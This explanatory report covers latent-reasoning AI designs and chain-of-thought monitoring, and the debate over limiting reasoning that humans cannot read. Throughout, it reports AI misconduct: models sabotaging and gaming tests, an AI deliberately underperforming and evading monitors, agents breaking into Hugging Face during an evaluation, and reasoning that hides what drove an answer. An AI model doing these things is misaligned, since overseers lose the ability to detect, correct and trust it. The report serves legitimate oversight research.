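# Limits on AI reasoning that humans cannot read: proposals, definitions and arguments

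## How models reason in text and in internal states

In September 2026, a dispute over one OpenAI model, Astra, drew public attention to whether governments, or AI companies by agreement, should stop developers from building models whose reasoning people cannot read. Today's leading models work through hard problems largely in written text, but several newer designs move part of that work into internal numbers. These designs differ in what they take out of the text and how much, so anyone drafting or judging a limit needs to know roughly how they work.

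### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The Quanta Magazine article *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains that the last list of numbers at the top, called the hidden state, holds what the model needs to predict the next token. The model uses the hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again.

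Nearly all leading models are transformers. Their central mechanism, attention, lets each layer use numbers that the model has already computed for earlier tokens. The model stores these numbers in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to compute them again.

Chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, mostly by rewarding correct final answers without grading the wording of the intermediate text.

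### Why an ordinary transformer has to write things down

Attention lets each layer use only what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. If a result first appears at layer 20, layer 21 can use it when the model processes the next token, but layers 1 to 20 cannot.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a short conversation in which a Google model interprets the same word inconsistently. A user tells the model that Fred took the day off, packed a fishing pole and drove to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model takes "bank" to mean a river bank, but when asked next whether Fred will find a cash machine there, it says this is highly likely. Earlier experiments on a smaller model suggest that this happens because the early layers held both meanings of the word and only deep layers settled on the river. When the model handled the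 later question, its early layers had no access to that conclusion and relied on the usual link between banks and cash machines. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often, though the flow of information that produces it has not changed.

When each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, each step must happen in a later layer than the last, so a long enough calculation runs out of layers. The model can continue by turning its top-layer result into a token, which enters at the bottom on the next forward pass and is available to every layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, points out that an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass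 through the text at some point.

The qualifier "sufficiently long" matters because a long problem does not always need a long chain of steps. For example, to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a person would go through it digit by digit. A transformer can compare digits in pairs at one layer, combine the pairs into fours at the next, and so on, which handles 1,024 digits in ten layers. Mozer and colleagues give this as one of many shortcuts that transformers can use. How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning therefore depends on the structure of the task as well as the number of layers.

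Korbak and colleagues combine two claims in what they call the externalized reasoning property. The first is that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks, and the second is that humans can by default understand what it writes there. The first claim rests on the transformer's architecture. The second has a weaker basis, which is that models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words the way people do. Even if both claims hold, some relevant reasoning can stay out of the text. The designs described next all reduce the model's need to write its reasoning down.

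### Recurrent depth: more computation before each token

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal numerical states without writing it out. Every transformer does a little of it within a single forward pass. The smallest design change that allows more is to send the internal state through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, and they call a model built this way a looped transformer.

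Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained such a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and only eight layers, in three groups:

- Two layers, the "prelude", turn the input tokens into internal vectors, e.
- Four layers form the block that repeats, R. Starting from a random state s₀, the model computes s₁ = R(e, s₀), then s₂ = R(e, s₁), and so on for r rounds. Each round receives e again, which keeps the loop stable.
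- Two layers, the "coda", convert the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With r rounds, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4r + 2 layers. One round gives a depth of eight, the number of layers the model actually has, and 32 rounds, roughly the average in training, give 132. Because the researchers varied the number of rounds at random during training, a user can run the finished model for more or fewer rounds. The model can also stop automatically when its state barely changes from one round to the next.

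A looped transformer still emits an ordinary token after its last round, which limits what looping can hide. Unrolled, it is a transformer with more layers, and Mozer and colleagues stress that results still move up through those layers as the text goes on. With a fixed number of rounds, the model still needs text for a long enough chain of steps. Looping increases the amount of computation between one readable token and the next, which a metric called opaque serial depth is meant to measure.

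Developers can also add looping to a finished model. Mozer and colleagues list methods that do this through further training, and several that repeat layers when the model runs, without any more training.

### Continuous thoughts: feeding the hidden state back

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced a different design at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They called it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model reduces its hidden state to one token and uses that token's embedding as its next input, whereas Coconut uses the hidden state itself.

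The model switches between two modes. In language mode it writes tokens as usual. A special marker opens latent mode, and from there each input is the hidden state that the previous forward pass produced:

question → marker → h₁ → h₂ → h₃ → marker → written answer

Each h is a "continuous thought", a vector with no word attached. In most experiments, Hao and colleagues fixed the number of these thoughts in advance. They also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop, which worked about as well.

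Training starts from written reasoning and removes it in stages. Researchers first train the model on complete worked solutions. They then replace the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on, scoring the model only on the text that remains. This rewards continuous thoughts for helping to predict later text, not for preserving the content of the sentences they replaced, so they may help in ways that have no counterpart in those sentences. CODI, a related method that *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) discusses alongside Coconut, stays closer to the written reasoning because it trains a model with continuous thoughts to match, at chosen steps, the internal states of a teacher model that reasons in words.

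Coconut and recurrent depth are often given the same label, but the difference between them matters a lot for a rule on unreadable reasoning. A looped model makes each token's computation deeper. Coconut feeds a top-layer result back into the bottom layer and starts a new forward pass, which an ordinary transformer can do only through text. With enough of these continuous thoughts, a model can carry out a chain of reasoning without producing any tokens in between. Each thought depends on the one before it, so training with n thoughts requires n + 1 forward passes in sequence, whereas an ordinary transformer processes a whole training text in parallel. The thoughts also take up room in the model's context, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes in a comparison of these methods, while extra rounds of a loop do not.

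Published tests of Coconut have used small models. Hao and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tested models with up to four billion parameters.

### Messages and memories made of numbers

Much current AI work uses several models, or several copies of one model, as "agents" that divide a task. They normally exchange text, which gives an overseer something else to read. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed that text as well. In one of their arrangements a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence:

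1. The planner reads the question and produces a set number of continuous thoughts (up to 80 in the experiments), feeding its hidden state back much as Coconut does.
2. The system copies the planner's whole key-value cache, from every layer, and places it in front of the critic's own.
3. The critic adds its own continuous thoughts and hands on the enlarged cache, and the refiner does the same.
4. The solver receives everything and writes the answer, the only text that any of the four produces.

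The method needs no training. Hidden states differ statistically from the word embeddings that the bottom layer normally receives, so the researchers multiply the hidden states by a correction matrix, computed once from the model's existing weights. They tested the method on ordinary published models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. A model that passes every inspection of its architecture can therefore still reason outside text, because the change is in the software around it.

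Agents can share a cache without reasoning latently. If the cache holds only what a model computed while reading a document, an overseer can read the same document. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes agents that each pass on three things joined end to end: the memory the agent inherited, the states it formed while reading, and the states from its own latent steps. Only the latent steps have no written counterpart, and they accumulate from agent to agent. The agents can also be different models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes a trained interface that converts one model's cache into a form that another model can use.

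Internal states can also outlast a single task. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, defines latent memory as memory carried in a model's internal representations rather than in stored text that people can read. In *Memorilla* (2026), a recent example, a fixed encoder turns pieces of text, such as past conversations or health records, into vectors and stores them once. For each new query, a trained module reads the store and produces a few "soft tokens", vectors that the model takes in alongside the words of the query. An operator could keep a copy of the original text, but what the model recalled for a given query would still be a set of vectors.

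### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

"Neuralese", the popular name for latent reasoning, originally referred to messages between agents. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used the term for the vectors that small networks learned to send each other in order to cooperate. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection. They succeeded, but an observer could not tell whether their messages gave coordinates or just announced "entering now". The paper tried to translate such messages by treating a vector and a phrase as equivalent if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world.

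*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, gave the word "neuralese" its present meaning and a much larger audience. In the story, a company called OpenBrain adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its model's written scratchpad in March 2027. An explanatory box beside the story describes a model that passes its internal vectors back to its early layers and has long-term memory banks made of vectors, some of them shared by all the agents in a company. The box also reproduces a diagram from the Coconut paper. Later posts such as *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* repeat the box's wording. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten expressed the hope that researchers debating whether to adopt neuralese would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*.

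"Neuralese" can now mean messages, feedback loops, memory and, in some recent usage, looped layers. A legal text that banned "neuralese" would leave unclear which of these were banned.

### How much a token can carry

The argument that text is a bottleneck rests on a simple calculation. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing one of them conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. A predictable token conveys less. Now take a hidden state of 12,288 numbers, the width of GPT-3, with 16 bits for each number:

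12,288 × 16 = 196,608 bits

That is about 11,800 times the token's maximum. *AI 2027* uses the same 16.6 bits per token and gives a figure of "over 1,000 times more information". The two figures are compatible because one 16-bit number holds about as much information as one token. The ratio is therefore close to the number of entries in the vector, and *AI 2027* refers only to vectors with several thousand entries.

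Both ratios compare storage capacity, and neither measures how much information a model puts into the vector or gets out of it. Many slightly different vectors may have the same effect on the next forward pass, in which case their differences carry no information. Zou and colleagues give a more conservative estimate, though it is also theoretical. Assuming that models represent concepts as directions in their internal space, they calculate that latent thoughts could be about 236, 377 and 471 times more efficient than text for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Models do lose information when they turn internal states into text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* divides this loss into two parts, the loss from compressing the internal state into a list of token probabilities and the further loss when the system picks a single token from that list.

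The comparison also covers only the route from a model's last layer back to its first. Attention already gives later tokens access to a great many internal values from earlier tokens, but that information can only move to higher layers.

### Strange text and hidden text

Two other developments also leave people unable to read a model's reasoning, and public argument easily runs them together with latent reasoning.

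A chain of thought can drift into text that no longer reads as normal language. Korbak and colleagues expect this risk to grow as developers use more computing power for training that rewards only correct answers, since such training does not reward legibility. Earlier research found that models drifted from readable English under similar rewards. *AI 2027* describes a deliberate version, in which developers train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English. In both cases the model still writes tokens, each carrying at most 16.6 bits, and a reader can try to decode them. A rule against illegible text would not cover a model that reasons without writing, nor would a ban on looped layers or continuous thoughts prevent illegible text.

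A company can also hide a readable chain of thought from its customers while its own staff and monitoring software can still read all of it. Korbak and colleagues treat publication as a separate question and don't recommend for or against it. Users who see the reasoning could report problems. But a company that publishes it has a legal and reputational motive to train the text to look harmless, and that training could make the text a worse guide to what the model is doing.

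## What monitoring readable reasoning achieves, and where it fails

The main argument for limiting latent reasoning is that developers already use written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model usually reads the first model's chain of thought, along with other records such as the commands the first model ran, and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or have a person look more closely.

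Models can reveal their own misbehavior in their chain of thought, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to how developers train reasoning models. Developers mostly don't grade the chain of thought, so a model gains little by making it look innocent, and it can contain things that training discourages in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" while misbehaving, and models that followed an attacker's planted instructions have written "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Reading the chain of thought has also helped researchers find faulty tests, for example where a model remembered the answer or a software bug caused the model to fail.

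### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful for monitoring. The much stronger one is that a model can't do some tasks without writing down its reasoning. An AI system that tried to copy itself out of a company's servers, or to sabotage a project without getting caught, would have to plan ahead. An ordinary transformer needs its text as working memory for a long enough plan, so even a model with every motive to hide the plan would have to write part of it down.

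The other reason is propensity: models often write out reasoning they could have done internally. This habit lets a monitor catch misbehaviour on easier tasks, but nothing in the architecture enforces it. A training penalty on long reasoning could weaken the habit, as could a model's awareness that someone is reading its reasoning.

Korbak and his co-authors could not say how much of monitoring's record so far comes from necessity (the model has to write out its reasoning to do the task) and how much from propensity (it tends to write it out even when it doesn't have to). This matters a great deal for a design-based limit, because propensity could fade in an ordinary transformer even if a ban on latent-reasoning architectures preserved necessity. The paper concedes that necessity also has gaps. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, particularly once people routinely give models high-stakes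 work. A model might also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the rest in its activations, the internal numbers it computes along the way. When a task does not require written reasoning, a clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Four ways to lose it

New architectures are only one of the four threats to monitorability in the paper. The other three can all arise in an ordinary transformer:

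- **Scale.** More training on correct answers alone could worsen the drift into illegible text.
- **Grading the reasoning.** A developer may reward chains of thought for being short, polite or well argued. The text then reflects what the grader likes as well as what the model needs for its answer.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights usually write both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can change the reasoning too. Pressure can also build across training runs. If developers use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training environments, the flaws that survive are the ones that models exploit without writing anything the monitor recognises.

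A limit on architecture rules out one of these four. A broader rule could also forbid developers to grade the chain of thought, but Korbak and colleagues are wary of unconditional commitments of this kind. They think some forms of grading could plausibly make models reason more safely, though this is far from clear. They would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment, meaning how well a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend.

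### What OpenAI measured

The 2025 position paper called for direct measurements of monitorability, and OpenAI published a large set that December. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines the term as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. A score therefore describes a model and a monitor together, and a better monitor can raise it. The researchers built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of three kinds:

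- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change influenced the model.
- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
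- Outcome-property evaluations start from a fact about the result that researchers can check separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict that fact.

A useful score has to account for false alarms as well as misses. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a later study that reuses six of the evaluations, describes the measure for the outcome-property tests as the geometric mean of two rates: the share of real cases that the monitor flags and the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags 90% of real cases but clears only 40% of innocent ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

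In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also varied how long the monitor could reason, and found that its performance improved faster with extra reasoning when it could see the chain of thought. This is encouraging for the idea of using a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one. However, scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to please the user too much.

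In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Korbak and his co-authors had worried about this kind of reward-based training. OpenAI cautions that it has only two data points and does not rule out a decline at much larger scale.

Model size had a clearer effect. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can reason more internally, much as a recurrent-depth model can with extra loops. OpenAI tested this by training a family of models whose initial training spanned a hundredfold range of computing power, giving them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, and comparing them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also used more computing power, which is part of what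 OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. The exact tradeoff between monitorability and computing power is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was far from the trend.

Monitors also did better when they could send the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. Most of the gain came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying. The replies alone helped less, which fits the idea that a model's reasoning reveals more than its answers to users.

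### Whether models can control what they write

Everything so far assumes that models are not trying to fool the monitor. Researchers find deliberate evasion hard to test because current models seldom have a reason to attempt it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described an indirect test. Researchers took problems from established benchmarks and added an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it only in lower case or to avoid a certain word. They called the rate at which a model succeeded its controllability. The argument is that a model that cannot keep a single word out of its reasoning will also struggle to keep out a whole plan.

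Chen, McCarthy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could control their chains of thought when instructed to, and the current frontier models among them succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The researchers' own summary, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final outputs but only 2.7% of its chains of thought. The models generally understood the instructions, and they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking them but continued to do so.

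Larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, which cut one open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Control was also weaker when a model needed its chain of thought to get the answer right, as one would expect from the necessity argument. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points.

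Readers of the summary questioned the substitute. One pointed to SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. The success rate rose from 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another reader worried less about models avoiding forbidden words than about a model steering its reasoning towards a respectable excuse for what it wants to do. A co-author replied that this should be harder than avoiding a word, but agreed that someone would have to test it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* lends these doubts some support. Across 12 models, the relation between controllability and monitorability depended on the instruction and the monitoring test used, so one controllability score is a poor guide to how well monitoring will work.

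Within six months of proposing controllability as an early warning, OpenAI released a model with much higher controllability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. In its report on the model's system card (the developer's technical safety document), the news site Forkast puts controllability at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

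OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, which it takes as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If that is right, propensity has weakened while necessity still holds. OpenAI also stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol. But the March result no longer describes the newest models, and the researchers who reported it never knew why controllability was so low.

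### Why developers rely on monitoring, and the Hugging Face attack

Developers who have to argue that a model is safe to use have few kinds of evidence besides its written reasoning. They can test its behaviour, but the model may recognise the test. In a November 2026 study described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes that OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding tool. Good behaviour in such a test may not carry over to real work, and OpenAI found this problem by examining the models' written reasoning. Tools that read internal states might one day replace the text, but Korbak and colleagues expected this to require further research breakthroughs.

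Monitoring also continues after release, when a developer can no longer choose the tasks. OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. It still monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Inside the company, it monitors complete records, including chains of thought. A loss of monitorability therefore weakens a safeguard already in use.

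An attack in July 2026 showed how much monitoring depends on someone reading the reasoning in time. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same month, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

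Galetti (2026), in the newspaper opinion piece *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, claims that inspection of the agents' chains of thought forced OpenAI to admit responsibility. Even if the chains of thought were not that decisive, they gave investigators a view of what the agents were trying to do, which a record of network traffic would not easily provide. They did not stop the agents, and readable reasoning offers protection during an attack only if a monitor reads it and raises an alarm, and someone acts.

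The week's delay could mean that no monitor covered those runs, that a monitor raised an alarm nobody followed up, or that the reasoning looked harmless. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so the incident should not be treated as a failed trial of monitoring. OpenAI lists universal monitoring among the steps it took to secure its internal work on Astra and similar models, which suggests but does not prove that coverage had been incomplete. A ban on latent reasoning would not have fixed incomplete coverage. But if the agents had reasoned latently, investigators would have had only their actions and messages to examine.

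### What the text leaves out

A more basic objection from sceptics is that the text may have little to do with how a model reached its answer. Their best-known evidence is an April 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers gave two models test questions with hints and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints.

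Both models are now old, and later work has complicated the result. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint-mention test counted as faithful by other measures. The low percentages in the Anthropic study may therefore exaggerate how often the text misrepresents the reasoning. Even so, a monitor looking for an explicit mention would have missed most cases.

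More recent findings add to the sceptics' case. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a tool that Anthropic uses to translate a model's internal states into English. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had the means to blackmail him. It refused to do so, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the translated states included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, while in most of them the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this. The translations are produced by a trained model and could be wrong. If they are roughly right, the written reasoning left out information relevant to judging the refusal.

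In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a monitor performed much worse when it could read the other model's reasoning. The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, look for violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a simulation. With the record of actions alone, the monitor missed 19% of the records that contained violations. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The institute says models from one family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process full chains of thought with OpenAI models only.

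### Whether useful evidence is enough

Defenders of monitoring usually reply that a monitor needs useful evidence, not a complete record. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) says that a chain of thought may help a monitor even if it does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. This reply depends on distinguishing monitorability from faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer. A false explanation may still be informative, especially if it contradicts other evidence.

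Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested a small model's arithmetic by adding the correct answer to a question as a user's guess and recording whether this changed the model's own answer. When it did, the model's final answer contradicted the last step of its written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% in other cases. The written calculation had evidently not produced the answer, and the contradiction revealed this. The Decoder describes a similar case from earlier research, in which a model worked out all ten correct answers to a test in its chain of thought, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones. This chain of thought would give a monitor very strong evidence that the model underperformed on purpose, although the article presents the case as a sign that reasoning text is becoming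 unreliable.

The same study also shows that the reply stops working when a model can argue well for any conclusion, because a monitor reading the text then has much less to find. On everyday-knowledge questions, where a plausible argument exists for almost any option, a telltale mismatch appeared in only 26% of the cases in which the model relied on the hint, compared with 7% of the others. Monitors did correspondingly worse. Their score is the chance that they rate a random hint-reliant case as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing would score 0.5. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with text from unrelated questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

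Even accurate reasoning text is of little use to a monitor that cannot judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one of the graded models, the jury chose the right grade 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Across three graded models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Yet there was some evidence that the text was connected to the computation. Removing an internal signal associated with one of the reasoning steps changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11.

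In a second experiment, Li and colleagues found a monitor that correctly picked out the answers that an authority's hint had changed. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning text had helped. This suggests testing the defenders' reply by comparing the same monitor with and without the text. The monitor with the text nearly always did much better in OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, but it did much worse in the British simulation. The reply is logically sound, but developers have to show that it holds for each new model, kind of behaviour and monitor. It also holds better for detecting misbehaviour than for ruling it out. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence even if the rest of the text is incomplete, but the absence of a plan is informative only if the model would have had to write one down in order to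 cheat.

### How much monitoring suffers when the text goes

A limit on latent reasoning makes sense only if models that reason latently are harder to monitor. Ferreira and colleagues tested this in August 2026 using versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One version answered immediately, one reasoned in text, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in continuous thoughts. SIM-CoT came with a decoder trained to turn each latent state back into a written step. The researchers trained all the versions to exploit hints to varying degrees, then compared ways of detecting when they did so.

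On arithmetic tasks, monitors that read the model's ordinary output did best on the version that reasoned in text. A monitor trained on a rough translation of the latent states into words closed that gap. For most tasks and versions, the best monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states as it gave its answer. Ferreira and his co-authors conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to internal states matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent.

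The conclusion held up less well on unfamiliar questions. On a second set of everyday-knowledge questions, the probe scored 0.76 on the text-reasoning version, 0.74 on CODI and 0.53, close to guesswork, on SIM-CoT. The successful monitors for latent reasoning had also been trained on labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect. An off-the-shelf language model with no such training scored 0.87 on a second set of arithmetic problems just by reading the written reasoning. This is a large practical advantage for text, because developers can't collect examples of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

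Looped models, which still write a chain of thought, gave a different picture. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in two small models from the Ouro family, again with hints. Their score allows for the answers that a model would have got right anyway:

score = share of correct hinted answers that the monitor flags ÷ share that the hint explains (at most 1)

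Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right with the hint and 60% without. The hint accounts for at least a third of the correct answers (0.3 ÷ 0.9), so a monitor that flags 20% of all the correct answers scores 0.6.

When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model to conceal its use of the hint, doubling the usual four loops to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Changes in accuracy did not account for the declines. Yet when Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no sign that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models also differed in their training data and methods.

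Taken at face value, these results favour limiting the amount of looping over banning looped designs. But both experiments used small models and planted hints, and following a hint takes very little reasoning. The necessity argument concerns harmful plans too long for a model to carry out without writing down its reasoning, so testing it would require a latent-reasoning model capable of such a plan.

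## What developers gain from reasoning outside text

A limit on latent reasoning would deny developers whatever they would have gained from it, which could be better answers, the same answers with fewer tokens, or a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one. Published results are easy to misread because researchers differ in what they hold constant when they compare a latent-reasoning model with an ordinary one. A looped model does more computation per token than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, so the extra computation alone may explain a higher score.

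### Fewer tokens, in small experiments

Experiments with Coconut, which feeds hidden states back into the model in place of words, directly test whether a model can reach the same answer with less text. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 in several ways on three sets of problems. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per problem, counting each hidden state fed back as a token.

| Problems | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut's staged training, but no continuous thoughts |
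|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens | 21.6%, 2.3 tokens |
| ProntoQA (constructed logic problems) | 98.8%, 92.5 tokens | 99.8%, 9.0 tokens | 99.9%, 3.0 tokens |
| ProsQA (constructed logic problems that need search) | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens | 95.5%, 8.2 tokens |

On the constructed problems, Coconut did as well as written reasoning or much better, with far fewer tokens. So did a model trained on the same schedule, which removed its written steps in stages, but without continuous thoughts, so the training schedule explains nearly all of the gain on those problems. Continuous thoughts made a clear difference only in mathematics, where Coconut still scored almost nine points below written reasoning.

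Hao and his co-authors also argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In one ProsQA problem, the model initially favoured one branch, with a probability of 0.33, but after a second continuous thought it gave a probability of 0.87 to a step on a different branch. This could help a great deal on problems with many dead ends, but the evidence comes from tests of a 124-million-parameter model on puzzles designed to have them.

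### A smaller model doing the work of a larger one

Most of the better evidence since then concerns looped models, which still write a chain of thought. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* reports that the 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model from 2025 solved about 28% of a set of elementary mathematics problems, while OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, solved about 4%. OLMo-7B was a weak baseline, and the loops gave the smaller model much more computation per token.

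Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, made a stronger case with the Ouro models. They trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens and ran the whole stack of layers four times per token. The smaller version scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model nearly three times its size, scored 59.6%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2%. The advantage also shrank after both kinds of model were trained further to write long chains of thought. The larger Ouro model solved 64.7% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest at the first attempt, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3-8B.

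Ouro saves memory rather than computation. Four passes through its 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much computation per token as one pass through 5.6 billion, which is more than Qwen3-4B needs.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to find out what looping is worth when computation is equal. They describe a looped model by its effective size, the number of parameters an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well after training on the same amount of text:

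effective size = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once counts the parameters used once per token, N_rec counts those in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. Four passes through one block would be as good as four separate blocks if φ were 1, and repetition would add nothing if φ were 0. The researchers measured φ at 0.46, so four passes are as good as 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 separate blocks but take as much computation as four. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much computing power to train as one with a billion. A test with about 20 times the computing power of their largest budget showed a similar disadvantage.

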